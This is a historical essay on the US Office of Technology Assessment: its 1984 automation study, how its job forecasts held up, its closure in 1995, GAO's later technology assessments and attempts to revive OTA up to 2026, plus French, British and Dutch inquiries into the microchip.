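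For the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) *Computerized Manufacturing Automation* (1984), Marjory Blumenthal directed a team of about five, who worked with an advisory panel of 24. The panel included managers from IBM, Lockheed and the tractor maker Deere, officials from the car workers' and machinists' unions, the president of a robot manufacturer, an investment analyst and several academics. Its members offered criticism but did not sign the report. OTA's staff had to listen to both sides but took responsibility for the text themselves, unlike the automation commission, which had needed wording that three union presidents and the head of IBM could all accept.

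The staff held workshops on the technology, the firms that made it, and labour markets. Contractors surveyed training schemes and helped with 18 case studies, four on working conditions and 14 on education and training. One contractor, Harley Shaiken of MIT, also sat on the panel advising on the report. In OTA's early years, contractors had written many of the reports. Blair recalled that congressional staff found these hard to absorb, and OTA's own analysts gradually took over the writing.

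In March 1983 the team published an interim memorandum on how to forecast job losses. Twenty-nine outside reviewers and contributors, including a BLS economist and officials from other unions, then helped with the full report, as did seven OTA colleagues from outside the team. Finally, the board decided to release the report, which did not commit board members to its findings. Under the act, the board could withhold a report from the public only on grounds allowed by the Freedom of Information Act or where national security laws required it.

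The study had a project director by April 1982. The team planned to finish in late 1983 but published in April 1984, so the study took at least two years, at the long end of the usual 18 to 24 months.

The finished book ran to more than 460 pages, with a summary of about 20. Committee aides read OTA's reports more often than members did, and there were one-page versions for members. After a report came out, OTA analysts briefed committees, testified, and commented on draft bills. Blair thought this follow-up work was especially valuable during the debates on the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, when both sides of a committee could ask OTA how a clause would affect a particular state.

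### Options instead of recommendations

OTA's first assessment contained recommendations. Blair told Statecraft that the staff soon regarded this as a mistake, and later reports set out options and their likely consequences instead. Blair explained that choosing a policy requires value judgments, which are outside the scope of a technical study.

OTA also had political reasons to avoid firm recommendations. During the 1972 debate Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected that the report accompanying the bill called OTA's board a "policymaking body", and supporters promised that the office would not tell Congress what to do. The board, which chose the director, had six members from each party, so a firm recommendation on a disputed subject might have angered half of them.

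The political scientist Bruce Bimber's central argument in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) is that OTA stayed neutral to survive. An adviser who serves a single master gains by supporting that master's policies, but OTA served committees from both chambers and needed support from both parties, so taking sides would have made it more enemies than allies.

In OTA's first years, board members placed their own aides on the staff, and by 1977 even a fellow Democrat on the board was accusing its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, of using the agency for personal political purposes. The next director, Russell Peterson, took over hiring despite a senator's threat to halve the budget. He then drew up a list of subjects for OTA to study, based partly on suggestions from more than 5,000 outsiders, and committee chairs on the board saw it as competition for their own requests. John Gibbons,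 who became director in 1979, went back to asking the committees what they needed and stayed for 14 years. By contrast, Nixon abolished the president's science advisory committee in January 1973, after some of its members opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

Bimber's theory explains why OTA's staff wanted to look neutral, but it does not show that every report was neutral. The 1984 report, which offered Congress four strategies, is a good one to check.

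| Strategy | Main argument for | Main argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Continue current policy | It may be too early to know what the government should do | Other countries may benefit sooner, and Congress may miss the chance to limit harm |
| Promote the technology | Helps industry compete and supports defence | Could worsen unemployment and overload training programmes |
| Invest in workers | Could prevent bad working conditions and later spending on displaced workers | Might not raise productivity enough to keep up with other countries |
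| Do both | Helps industry compete while limiting social harm | Coordinating many federal activities takes administrative and legal work |

The staff apparently preferred doing both. The drawbacks of the other three options are lost jobs, lost markets or lost time, while the drawback of doing both is mostly paperwork. The summary does not mention that doing both would probably cost the most. Elsewhere the staff wrote that it was "essential" for the government, schools and industry to begin planning for the long-term effects on jobs, which is effectively a recommendation.

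The options were still useful to a member who rejected the combined strategy, because the same report gave the case for doing nothing. It also listed specific measures, such as changing average working hours, and noted the objection that this could cut workers' pay. One leading congressman complained to The New York Times that Congress needed clear advice rather than a list. Richard Sclove, writing for the Woodrow Wilson Center, objected that OTA gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because analysts make value judgments when they decide what to study and which effects to count. His point applies to the table above, which owes much of its persuasive effect to the choice of headings.

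### Sorting out the robot forecasts

Forecasts about robots were common by 1982, and the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation and the Workplace* (1983) collected a sample from the press. Sources in the car industry said that each robot eliminated 1.7 jobs. A manager at the consultancy Arthur D. Little expected automation to cut the factory workforce by 20 to 25 per cent within a decade. Business Week reported that factory and office automation could affect 45 million jobs, 45 per cent of the total.

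Nobody can test the last of these, because "affect" can mean anything from abolishing a job to putting a new screen on the desk. The robot figure is more useful. The same memorandum gives fewer than 5,000 robots in the United States in 1981. At 1.7 jobs each, they would have eliminated fewer than 8,500 jobs, at a time when manufacturers employed about 20 million people. Even twenty times as many robots would have eliminated about 170,000 jobs, or less than 1 per cent of manufacturing employment. OTA's staff did not include this calculation in the memorandum, but the calculation helps to explain why they rejected the idea of mass unemployment in the near future.

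The office divided the forecasts by method. "Engineering" estimates compare what a machine can do with what people do. Suppose a factory needs 6,000 welds an hour, a welder makes 200 and a robot makes 600. Ten robots could replace 30 welders, so the forecaster estimates that each robot eliminates three jobs. But the manager may keep ten welders to watch the machines and finish awkward joints. If cheaper production then raises sales, the firm may need more people in the paint shop. The forecaster also has to guess how good robots will be in ten years.

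"Economic" estimates, such as the BLS projections, start from the whole economy. They account for sales and trade but rely on past staffing patterns, which caused many of BLS's largest errors. Automation would make those patterns even less reliable, because a firm that connects its design office to its machine tools may reorganise the whole factory.

The staff concluded that nobody had an accepted, reliable method, and recommended combining the two approaches with a study of who would be looking for work. The answer was more cautious than a committee might have wanted, but it was sound, and it gave Congress a way to question later alarming estimates.

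The experts at OTA's labour workshop in July 1982 disagreed about whether forecasters needed to measure the features of each new technology or could manage with economic data. The staff reported the disagreement and let readers follow it by printing participants' papers in an appendix, including one by Faye Duchin of Wassily Leontief's research institute in New York. The automation commission had also published outside studies without endorsing them, but its members left their differences over working hours out of their report.

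The staff also presented both sides of the debate over how quickly automation would affect jobs. Economists generally expected new machines to spread slowly, because firms do not scrap good equipment and can often reduce staff as people leave. As a counterexample, the memorandum cited West German printing, where employment fell by 21.3 per cent between 1970 and 1977 while output per hour rose by 43.5 per cent. If hours per worker stayed about the same, output must have grown by roughly 13 per cent even as employment fell.

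### What OTA forecast and how it looks now

In 1984 the staff forecast that factory automation would not change national employment massively during the rest of the decade, though it would worsen unemployment for some people and places. They thought its long-term effect on the number and kind of jobs could be "enormous".

| Forecast in 1984 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No massive change in national employment before 1990 | Unemployment fell from 7.5 per cent in 1984 to 5.3 per cent in 1989, and factory employment barely changed | Right |
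| Possibly worse unemployment in the Great Lakes and Middle Atlantic states | Between 1984 and 1989 Michigan's rate fell from about 11 to 7 per cent, and Pennsylvania's fell below the national rate | Unclear: the rates might have fallen further without automation |
| Factories without production workers only a remote possibility for 10 to 15 years | Such factories were still very rare in 1999 | Right |
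| In the long term, fewer machine operators and labourers and more engineers and technicians | Machine operators' jobs fell by 10 per cent between 1978 and 1989, while professional and technical work grew | Right direction |
| Continued rapid growth in sales of programmable equipment | American robot sales fell sharply in 1987 | Too optimistic about robots |
| Potentially enormous long-term effects on jobs | Factories lost about a third of their jobs between 2000 and 2010, but imports and recession also played a part | No date or size to score |

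OTA's forecast for the 1980s was right, but so was the assumption that little would change. The forecast looks better when compared with those in the press. A manager at Arthur D. Little had expected the factory workforce to shrink by at least a fifth in ten years, but it shrank by less than 4 per cent between 1982 and 1992. OTA also did better than BLS on machine operators, whose number BLS had expected to rise, though OTA forecast only a direction, which is easier to get right.

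The staff's most useful prediction was that automation was "not a panacea" and that managers also needed to redesign products, cut stocks of parts and improve labour relations. General Motors spent billions on robots in the 1980s with disappointing results. The California factory it opened with Toyota in late 1984 used fairly ordinary machinery and Toyota's methods, and soon needed far less labour per car than most of General Motors' own plants.

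OTA's 1986 report on displaced workers took a wider view, partly because the House Committee on Small Business had asked OTA to examine trade as well as technology. In the foreword, OTA said it expected displacement to remain an important issue for the rest of the decade and beyond, and singled out people who did mainly routine manual and mental tasks. Both points proved right. BLS later found that 4.3 million people had lost jobs they had held for at least three years because of closures and cutbacks between 1985 and 1989, when the economy was growing strongly. In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane based an influential theory of how computers change work on the distinction between routine and other tasks.

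### What Congress did with the automation work

Congress never adopted the national automation strategy that the 1984 report discussed, but two laws passed in 1988 resemble parts of OTA's work. One, the trade act, turned the National Bureau of Standards into the National Institute of Standards and Technology and set up regional centres to pass its manufacturing methods on to smaller firms. OTA had suggested a "manufacturing institute" that might build on the research centres at the same bureau. Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina, who promoted the regional centres, had sat on OTA's board in its first year. This connects OTA to the law, but alarm about Japanese competition would explain the law without that connection.

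The trade act also expanded help for displaced workers, and a separate law required larger employers to give 60 days' notice of plant closures and mass layoffs. The New Atlantis lists worker dislocation among the subjects on which OTA's reports "correlate directly" with later laws. A Labor Department task force had also called for a new programme for displaced workers in December 1986, and unions had wanted advance notice for years. OTA's staff probably helped committees write the laws, but Congress might have passed them anyway.

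### Accuracy and balance across the agency's work

No one appears to have systematically scored OTA's forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics can compare its projected number of typesetters with the actual number ten years later, but most OTA reports contain options, conditions and directions of change, which are harder to check. OTA also covered subjects from hip fractures to nuclear waste, so anyone scoring its forecasts fairly would have to judge hundreds of very different statements. Most retrospective judgments come from former staff, supporters and opponents, who choose their own examples.

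OTA's 1983 study of lie detectors has held up well. It found no scientific support for using the tests to screen employees, though the tests detected lies better than chance in criminal investigations. Congress restricted their use by private employers in 1988. A National Academies committee reviewed the evidence again in 2003 and also found the tests too inaccurate for security screening.

The favourite example of Blair, who ran OTA's energy programme, is electricity. Many power companies warned that the system would collapse if Congress opened it to competition. OTA concluded that it could cope if the change was made carefully, and Blair says that this is what happened. That is true of most of the country, but California's reform was badly designed, and the state suffered blackouts and soaring prices in 2000 and 2001.

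OTA's forecast on missile defence is harder to judge. In April 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, wrote in a background paper for OTA that the chance of a near-perfect shield using lasers and similar weapons was "so remote" that policy should not depend on it. Republicans attacked the paper as biased. Two fuller studies, in 1985 and 1988, were also pessimistic, and the United States never built the shield. But Democrats used the 1988 study to argue for spending less on the programme, so the forecast may have contributed to the outcome it predicted. Supporters of the programme can say that it never had a proper test.

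Houghton claims that OTA's work between 1985 and 1990 made it clear that the planned economies of the Soviet bloc were bound to fail. Without a date or a definition of failure, this claim cannot be checked. Houghton is more convincing on a smaller point, that OTA "usually erred on the optimistic side" about what technology could do. The 1984 report's expectations for the robot market fit this description, but Carter's paper does not.

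Even conservatives had mixed opinions of OTA's impartiality. In a 1984 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found OTA's quality control as careful as that of the other congressional agencies, but accused some of the staff of putting opposition to missile defence ahead of balanced analysis. In surveys, most congressional aides called the reports useful. Some reports lasted. OTA reissued its 1975 study of oil tanker safety in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska.

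## Why Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, and what replaced it

Congress closed OTA in September 1995, less than a year after Republicans won control of both chambers. Critics said the office was slow and biased and duplicated other agencies' work. All three complaints had some basis, but the record more strongly suggests that the new majority closed it to set an example by cutting Congress's own budget. OTA was easy to cut because few members used it.

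### The votes of 1995

The Republicans had campaigned on the Contract with America, which included a promise to cut House committee staff by a third. According to Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, was looking for an agency to eliminate because this would give Republicans the moral authority to make deeper cuts in federal departments.

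The Speaker appoints the House members of OTA's board. In 1995 the House formally appointed nobody, so the senators carried on alone. It was the House's turn to supply the chair, so the board could not choose one as the act required. The vacancies were probably an early sign of the decision to close the office rather than a cause, since the leadership could have closed it even with a full board. But the vacancies left OTA without six House members who had a formal reason to speak for it.

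Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had served on the board, led the rescue. The plan was to move OTA into the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions, with about 140 of its 190 jobs and $15 million of its $22 million budget. After a disputed vote on 21 June, Democrats came close to a revolt over the leadership's handling of it, and the leaders agreed to hold it again. The House then backed the plan by 220 votes to 204, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, reported at the time. At least 15 Republicans must have voted for it, even if every Democrat did. (The Congressional Research Service, in its history of OTA, wrongly reports that the plan failed.)

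The rescue failed in the Senate, where the Republican members had formally backed closing OTA. James Billington, the Librarian of Congress, also opposed the transfer. Graves and Schuman suggest that taking in OTA might have cut into the budget of his library, which includes the CRS. On 20 July senators voted 54 to 45 against keeping OTA's functions, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close OTA, with $6.1 million for an "orderly shutdown" (Congressional Record, 1995).

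OTA closed on 29 September. President Clinton vetoed the bill the following week, saying that Congress should not settle its own budget before everyone else's. He signed an identical bill on 19 November, so the decision to close OTA became law seven weeks after the office had shut.

### Slowness and duplication

Robert Walker, who chaired the House Science Committee in 1995, thought OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". A study could take two years, the length of a Congress, so a chair who requested one in the spring after an election might not receive it until after the next election. Julie Gorte, a former staff member, replied in The New Atlantis that OTA worked on slow, hidden problems rather than immediate threats. The staff also briefed committees before finishing a study, and in their busiest periods testified more than once a week.

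The complaint that OTA was slow was fair, but it does not explain the closure well. In OTA's early years, critics had accused it of producing too many short analyses. Congress kept funding the office after a Senate subcommittee asked about overruns in 1979. The House Appropriations Committee would not have named the National Academies among the bodies that could take over if it had mainly wanted speed, because the Academies often took longer than OTA.

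Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, argued that the CRS and the audit agency GAO could do OTA's work. The agencies' work did overlap somewhat. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican on OTA's board, defended the office by citing its study of the Social Security Administration's plan to buy new computers, which had helped to save $368 million. But GAO had found problems with that plan before OTA studied it.

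The Senate Appropriations Committee undermined the argument that OTA duplicated the CRS's work when it opposed OTA's transfer to the CRS. It described the two bodies' purposes and methods as "quite different" and feared that a merger would substantially harm the CRS. If OTA had been repeating the CRS's work, its staff should have fitted in easily. Nor did anyone quickly take over OTA's work. GAO published no technology assessment until 2002, and by 2020 Congress had still not told the CRS to produce any.

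Gingrich had a different objection, that members of Congress did not need an intermediary because they could talk to scientists directly. A story in The New Atlantis suggests otherwise. A congressman wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's budget because it funded research on "automatic teller machines and gambling". Vernon Ehlers, a physicist and House member, happened to meet him and explained that the "ATM" research concerned a way of transmitting data and the "gambling" research was mathematics. OTA would probably not have prevented the mistake, but members who don't know they have misunderstood something won't think to call a scientist.

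### Missile defence and the charge of bias

Conservatives had distrusted OTA since Senator Kennedy's time as chairman of its board. Their main evidence from the 1980s was OTA's work on President Reagan's missile-defence plan. Ashton Carter, a contractor, wrote a pessimistic paper on the plan in 1984, and OTA published it without the advisory-panel review that its full assessments received. The Heritage Foundation complained that the paper disclosed sensitive information, and that OTA's director then asked three analysts unsympathetic to missile defence to review it. After a 1988 OTA study concluded that the system might stop only a "modest fraction" of Soviet missiles, Senator Jesse Helms called OTA "obsessed" with discrediting the project.

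OTA's defenders reply that its science was right. Bill Foster, a physicist in the House, made this argument in 2019, after the Defense Department had cancelled a multibillion-dollar missile-defence programme because of technical failures. *OTA Revival Hits A Wall* (2019), from Rep. Sean Casten's office, quotes Foster's complaint that members mistook a correct scientific point for a partisan one. This is a good argument about the physics, but it does not answer the complaint about procedure, because OTA had let one author, without a panel, judge the president's best-known defence project.

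The choice of subjects was a subtler problem, because a study could treat both sides fairly and still address a question that only Democrats wanted answered. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's first day until the end of 1994, so every request from a House committee came from a Democratic chair. The committee's senior Republican normally had to agree to a request but did not choose the topic.

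It is hard to tell how much this mattered in 1995, because most Republicans who thought OTA too liberal rarely said so in public. The party was also divided. Grassley and Ted Stevens defended the office in the Senate, while Harry Reid, a Democrat, called it a luxury. The best evidence against bias as the main cause is that Congress raised the limit on OTA's staff from 139 to 143 in 1984, at the height of the dispute. Carter's paper came out that year, and Republicans controlled the Senate.

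### Few users and a useful example

Any member of Congress could ask the CRS a question, and by the early 2000s it was answering about half a million a year. OTA worked mainly for committee chairs, and many of the members elected in 1994 hardly knew it existed. According to Houghton, only 31 members had ever served on its board. OTA's most prominent defenders in 1995, Houghton, Grassley, Stevens and Kennedy, had all done so.

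OTA's supporters could answer that it served 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees a year and that anyone could read its reports. But the committees were about to lose a third of their staff. The House committees also all had new chairs, and none of them had ever commissioned an OTA study as chair, because no Republican had run a House committee for 40 years. Support for OTA went well beyond its board, with 220 House members voting for Houghton's plan, but it was not enough to overcome the Senate.

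Closing OTA saved little money. The agency cost about one dollar in every 70,000 that the federal government spent. Houghton's plan to keep it open would have cost $15 million in the first year, while closing it cost $6.1 million, so Congress saved about $9 million that year by rejecting the plan. David Mason of the Heritage Foundation told an appropriations hearing in April 1995 that OTA did "good work and useful work", but he wanted to abolish it anyway to strengthen the Republicans' case for cutting the rest of the government.

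That testimony is the clearest evidence for Graves and Schuman's view that Congress closed OTA far more to set an example than because of missile defence or bias. It also explains the timing, because the complaints about OTA were older than the promise to cut Congress. GAO lost about 900 staff between 1994 and 1996, more than four times OTA's entire workforce, but it survived, so Republicans could not point to it as an agency they had abolished. But a handful of conservatives had tried to end OTA's funding in 1993, before their party needed an example.

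Senator Grassley argued that closing OTA would save nothing, and credited it with helping to save $60 billion on the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal scheme to replace imported oil with fuel from sources such as coal. Graves and Schuman point out that this sum would have paid for OTA for several thousand years. Grassley's claim is too generous to OTA, since falling oil prices had already ruined the case for synthetic fuel when Congress ended the scheme. Closing OTA did not earn Republicans much credit either. Bruce Bimber found that the press tended to treat the closure as short-sighted, or as the end of a congressional perk like free ice deliveries.

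### GAO takes up the work

In 2001 Congress gave GAO up to $500,000 for a trial assessment. GAO studied the use of biometrics, such as fingerprints, to identify people at the border. It consulted 35 outside experts and published the result in November 2002, five months after the deadline. It completed two more assessments by 2005 and then none until 2010, although Congress had set aside $2.5 million for assessments in 2008.

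By the end of 2019 GAO had published 16 assessments in 17 years, ten of them since 2015. OTA had produced a few hundred book-length ones in 21 years, roughly as many in a typical year as GAO had in all 17. Lack of money was one reason GAO produced so few. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment that would have given it $30 million for a technology assessment centre, and senators told the agency to take on only studies that the leaders of both chambers supported.

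In 2018 Congress told GAO to give technology assessment a more prominent place. The agency set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics office in January 2019, with 49 staff and plans for 70 by that autumn and eventually 100 to 140. Not all of them make assessments, because the office also audits federal science programmes and writes guides to estimating the cost of large projects.

GAO published its first assessment of artificial intelligence in March 2018, and another, on machine learning in drug development, in December 2019. In April 2025 it reported on the environmental and human effects of generative AI, which produces text and images. It found that developers disclosed too little about their energy and water use for anyone to estimate it well. GAO has no general right to inspect private companies' records, whereas OTA's board could have threatened a subpoena.

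GAO's auditing habits also affect what Congress asks for. In February 2026, the two Republicans who lead the House Science Committee and its research subcommittee asked GAO to review all federal and state laws on AI, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Seek GAO Review of State and Federal AI Regulations* (2026). Such a review suits an audit agency, but OTA's purpose was to estimate what a technology would do.

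### Attempts to bring OTA back

OTA closed even though the 1972 act, which Congress never repealed, gave it the basis in law that Mondale thought such bodies needed. To reopen it, Congress would have to fund it and appoint a new board. Congress did something similar with the Administrative Conference, which advises federal agencies on procedure. It stopped funding the conference in 1995 and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

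OTA's supporters have tried many times to revive it. The Congressional Research Service lists the attempts up to early 2020. Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018), CongressDocket's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023) and Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) describe three other attempts in the table.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
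| 2001 | Bill for $20 million a year, with 87 co-sponsors | Died in committee |
| 2003 | The same sum, with 65 co-sponsors | Died in committee |
| 2007 | Senate energy bill with $25 million a year for OTA | Died in committee |
| 2011 and 2014 | Amendments for $2.5 million | House rejected both |
| 2016 | Amendment for $2.5 million | House rejected it, 179 to 223 |
| 2017 and 2018 | Similar amendments | House rejected both |
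| 2019 | $6 million in the House spending bill | House passed it; the final act left it out |
| 2019 and 2023 | Bills to rename OTA and let any member request studies | Died in committee |
| 2025 | Letter from 34 House Democrats asking for $6 million | OTA remains unfunded |

Supporters asked for much less money after 2007 and still lost. The 2010s amendments would have taken it from funds for the Capitol's buildings, which gave members another reason to vote no. The 2019 attempt got furthest, but it coincided with the expansion of GAO's office, as *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019) noted. Members who doubted the need for OTA could therefore point to an alternative that was already growing.

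Congress had also sought advice from the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a non-profit body that studies how government works. NAPA's October 2019 report examined whether Congress needed a separate office for science and technology. It found that committee staff had fallen by 38 per cent between 1981 and 2015, and recommended strengthening GAO and the CRS and creating a congressional science adviser to help members use the advice they received. The panel did not evaluate reviving OTA, because it thought Congress had made clear since 2002 that it wanted GAO to do the work. Michael McCord, a panel member, told a House hearing that 25 years without a consensus raised doubts about whether a new OTA could survive.

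Representative Sean Casten, who had campaigned on restoring OTA, asked whether the panel should have judged the politics. His question was fair, because Congress had asked the panel what it needed rather than what it would vote for. But McCord's doubt was also reasonable. At the same hearing, Frank Lucas, the committee's senior Republican, recalled that many Republicans had seen OTA as duplicative and no longer unbiased, much as its critics had said in 1995.

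### How GAO's design differs from OTA's

| | OTA | GAO's technology office |
|---|---|---|
| Who may request work | Committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board | Congress by law or in spending reports; committee chairs and senior minority members; GAO's head may also start work |
| Who governs it | Twelve members of Congress, six from each party | The comptroller general, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for 15 years |
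| Legal basis | The 1972 act, still in force | No act of its own; Congress gives directions with its spending bills |
| Budget | Its own | A share of GAO's |
| Recommendations | Options only, after its first report | Options in assessments; recommendations in audits |

A committee's senior minority member can request a GAO study without the chair, which corrects one of OTA's weaknesses. GAO's assessments have also become more like OTA's. The American Action Forum, a think tank, complained that GAO's reports contained few policy options, but GAO's 2019 assessment of drug development included several, one of which was to leave existing policy unchanged.

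OTA and GAO's technology office differ most in how they are governed. GAO's comptroller general serves a 15-year term and is harder to pressure than OTA's director, whom a board could dismiss. But OTA's board gave some members of Congress from both parties a personal stake in the office, and Graves and Schuman argue that this nearly saved it. GAO's technology office has no such group of members and depends on the standing of GAO as a whole, which disputes over GAO's other work can damage.

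### The position in late 2026

In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted to cut GAO's budget by 49 per cent. Agency officials warned that this could end its technology assessments, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need for Office of Technology Assessment*, by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, an advocacy group that wants OTA back. Congress did not enact the cut, and GAO received roughly $810 million for 2026.

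The House committee tried again in May 2026, with a cut of 25 per cent. Senate Republicans proposed $860 million in November, leaving the two versions about $250 million apart. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, traces the tension to GAO's findings that the White House has broken budget laws. The House version would also stop the comptroller general from suing under the main one of these laws without permission from Congress. The dispute is not about technology, but GAO's technology office would share in any cut. GAO has also had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025.

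NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from the temporary National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would give the office firmer legal protection by writing it into law for ten years, with $13.4 million a year. The office would also have to tell members at the start of each Congress which technologies it could analyse for them, which might help it reach a wider group of users than OTA did. The funding is modest. For a staff of 100, the lower end of GAO's long-term plan in 2019, it would come to $134,000 a person to cover pay, benefits and outside experts. A later Congress could also withhold the money while leaving the law in place, as Congress did with OTA.

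NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), a companion draft, would create the science adviser that NAPA had proposed. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members to introduce the bill on GAO's office. Representative Mark Takano's office said in late 2025 that it would reintroduce the bill to revive OTA, but gave no date. Congress has until 11 December 2026 to settle GAO's budget or extend the current one. Democrats, who have sponsored most of the attempts to bring OTA back, take power in January.

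## National inquiries into the microchip, 1978–1987

Nobody was developing the microprocessor commercially when the automation commission reported, but by 1978 it was cheap enough to put into cash registers, typewriters and machine tools. Unemployment had been rising in most rich countries since the oil shock of 1973–74, and many people expected the new machines to push it much higher. Four governments asked for advice within about two years of one another. An American panel published its findings in 1987, after the dates given in some of the most alarming forecasts had passed.

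| Country | Who asked | Who did the work | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | President Giscard d'Estaing, December 1976 | Two finance inspectors, with specialists writing the appendices | January 1978 |
| Britain | The Callaghan government, 1978 | The Cabinet Office think tank, an advisory council on research, and Department of Employment officials | 1978–79 |
| Netherlands | The Dutch government | An advisory group under the physicist G. W. Rathenau | Late 1979 |
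| Australia | The Fraser government, December 1978 | A committee under Rupert Myers, a metallurgist who ran the University of New South Wales | July 1980 |
| United States | The National Academies' own committee on science and public policy | A panel under Richard Cyert, the president of Carnegie Mellon University | 1987 |

Nearly all of them advised their countries to adopt microelectronics faster. They differed more over how many jobs would go.

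### The report to the French president

French ministers decided in April 1975 to set up a commission on computers. The president then asked Simon Nora, a senior finance inspector, to work out what the commission should study. Nora brought in a younger inspector, Alain Minc, and they delivered a complete policy 13 months after the request. Their report became a best-seller in France. The English edition, *The Computerization of Society* (1980), has an introduction by Daniel Bell, who had sat on the automation commission.

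Nora avoided a committee because, he told the president, a formal commission would have stifled the "candid, contradictory, and unorthodox opinions" of the specialists who wrote the 21 appendices and supporting papers. The automation commission did not address working hours, which suggests he had a point. He also admitted a drawback, which was that contributors were volunteers, so subjects that interested none of them went unexamined.

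In 1966 the automation commission could advise Washington to raise spending until the unemployed had work. Nora and Minc thought France could not do this, because households would spend much of the extra money on imports and the country was already struggling to pay for oil. They concluded that French firms had to match their foreign competitors' productivity, since a half-modernised industry would shed workers without becoming cheap enough to win new customers. Even successful exporters, however, would probably not sell enough to make up for all the lost jobs. Nora and Minc therefore wanted the government to direct the gains towards education, health, transport and culture, which need many workers and few imports, without making exporters bear the taxes.

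France's experience soon tested the claim about imports. From 1981 President Mitterrand's ministers raised public spending and benefits while other countries were restraining theirs. The trade deficit widened, the ministers devalued the franc three times in 18 months, and in March 1983 they reversed the policy.

### Thirty per cent of bank jobs

Nora and Minc thought that existing economic models could not predict the effect of computers on jobs, so they surveyed large companies. The companies cooperated on condition that only combined results were published, so outsiders cannot check individual answers.

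For banks, they wrote that new computer systems "would permit employment reductions affecting up to 30 percent of the personnel" over ten years, but added that nobody need be dismissed. The 30 per cent referred to the extra people banks would have had to hire to meet growing demand if each employee went on handling the same amount of business. For insurance companies, they thought savings of about 30 per cent were possible in the same period.

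The French banking regulator's *Concurrence et productivité* (Commission bancaire, 1990) shows that staff numbers in a constant sample of commercial banks rose by 1.3 per cent between 1980 and 1988. The predicted number alone would have led a reader to expect almost a third of bank clerks' jobs to disappear by then.

The forecast Nora and Minc actually made needs a different test. If a bank can do with 30 per cent fewer people than it otherwise would have needed, each employee must handle 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much business. At that pace, business per employee would have grown by about 33 per cent over the eight years the figures cover, so banks would have needed about 25 per cent fewer people than otherwise.

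| French commercial banks, 1980–88, after inflation | Growth per employee | Jobs saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nora and Minc's forecast, scaled to eight years | 33% | 25% |
| Deposits and loans | 66% | 40% |
| Net banking income | 23% or 30% | 19% or 23% |

The result depends on how one measures a bank's output. Using deposits and loans probably exaggerates the staff saving, because a loan twice as large does not need twice as many clerks. Using income probably understates it, because competition was reducing banks' margins and customers received much of the benefit. (The regulator gives two figures for income, one in the text and another in the annex.) The actual saving was likely somewhere between these estimates, which would make the forecast about right as Nora and Minc worded it.

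It is less clear that computers caused the slowdown in hiring. Banks had been adding 5 to 10 per cent to their staff each year while they opened branches and signed up new customers. About 35 per cent of French adults had a bank account in the 1960s, 89 per cent in 1980 and 99 per cent in 1986. Once nearly everyone had an account, hiring would have slowed anyway. Nora and Minc had also noticed that banks had begun to hire less in the previous year or two, so part of the slowdown was visible when they wrote. A naive forecast of constant staff numbers would have been only 1.3 per cent out. Computers clearly contributed, though. Payment cards rose from 2.5 per cent of cashless payments in 1983 to 14.5 per cent in 1988.

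Combes and Ourvoie found in *L'évolution des activités et l'emploi dans les banques* (around 1986) that almost everyone agreed French banks had too many staff. Most employees were in their thirties, so without new decisions a large reduction would not come for 15 to 20 years, when they retired. Banks were offering early retirement and hiring fewer but better-qualified people, roughly as Nora and Minc had described.

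The cuts came sooner than that, but after the ten years were up. The Commission bancaire (1999) reported that bank staff numbers in Europe had generally fallen slightly since the end of the 1980s. According to Revue Banque, the main group of French commercial banks lost 30,000 employees in the ten years to the late 1990s, and falling margins had halved the number of jobs that a given volume of loans could support. Around 1990 a minister told the Assemblée nationale that banks and other credit institutions employed about 450,000 people. The French Banking Federation counted 368,800 at the end of 2025, in its *Chiffres clés et évolution de l'emploi dans le secteur bancaire en 2025* (2026). The two totals cover different sets of institutions, but at face value they imply a fall of 18 per cent in about 35 years.

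The regulator's figures leave out insurers, so they don't show whether the insurance forecast was right. Nora and Minc's forecast for services as a whole was much less accurate. They had studied only banks, insurance, social security, the post and office work, and asked whether their conclusion held for the entire sector. "Intuition says yes," they wrote, under a heading in which they predicted no more new jobs in services. They expected large manufacturers to grow with roughly the same number of workers. Over the next ten years total employment in France hardly changed, but services' share of it rose from a little over half to more than 60 per cent, while industry lost about a million jobs. They also expected business mail to decline gradually as firms sent documents electronically, but French mail volumes kept growing until about 2008.

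### Britain and the Netherlands

British ministers took up the subject in 1978, soon after a BBC documentary about the chip had alarmed viewers. They relied on existing advisers instead of appointing a new commission. The Cabinet Office think tank wrote a paper on jobs and social effects, a council of scientists and industrialists reported on how firms could use semiconductors, and a Department of Employment group studied the demand for labour. All three bodies finished within months. They rejected the idea that chips would cause mass unemployment, and warned that Britain would lose more jobs if its competitors automated first.

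The trade unionists Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman disagreed, forecasting in *The Collapse of Work* (1979) that Britain would lose about five million jobs in 25 years. The number of people in work instead rose from about 25 million in 1979 to about 28 million in 2003.

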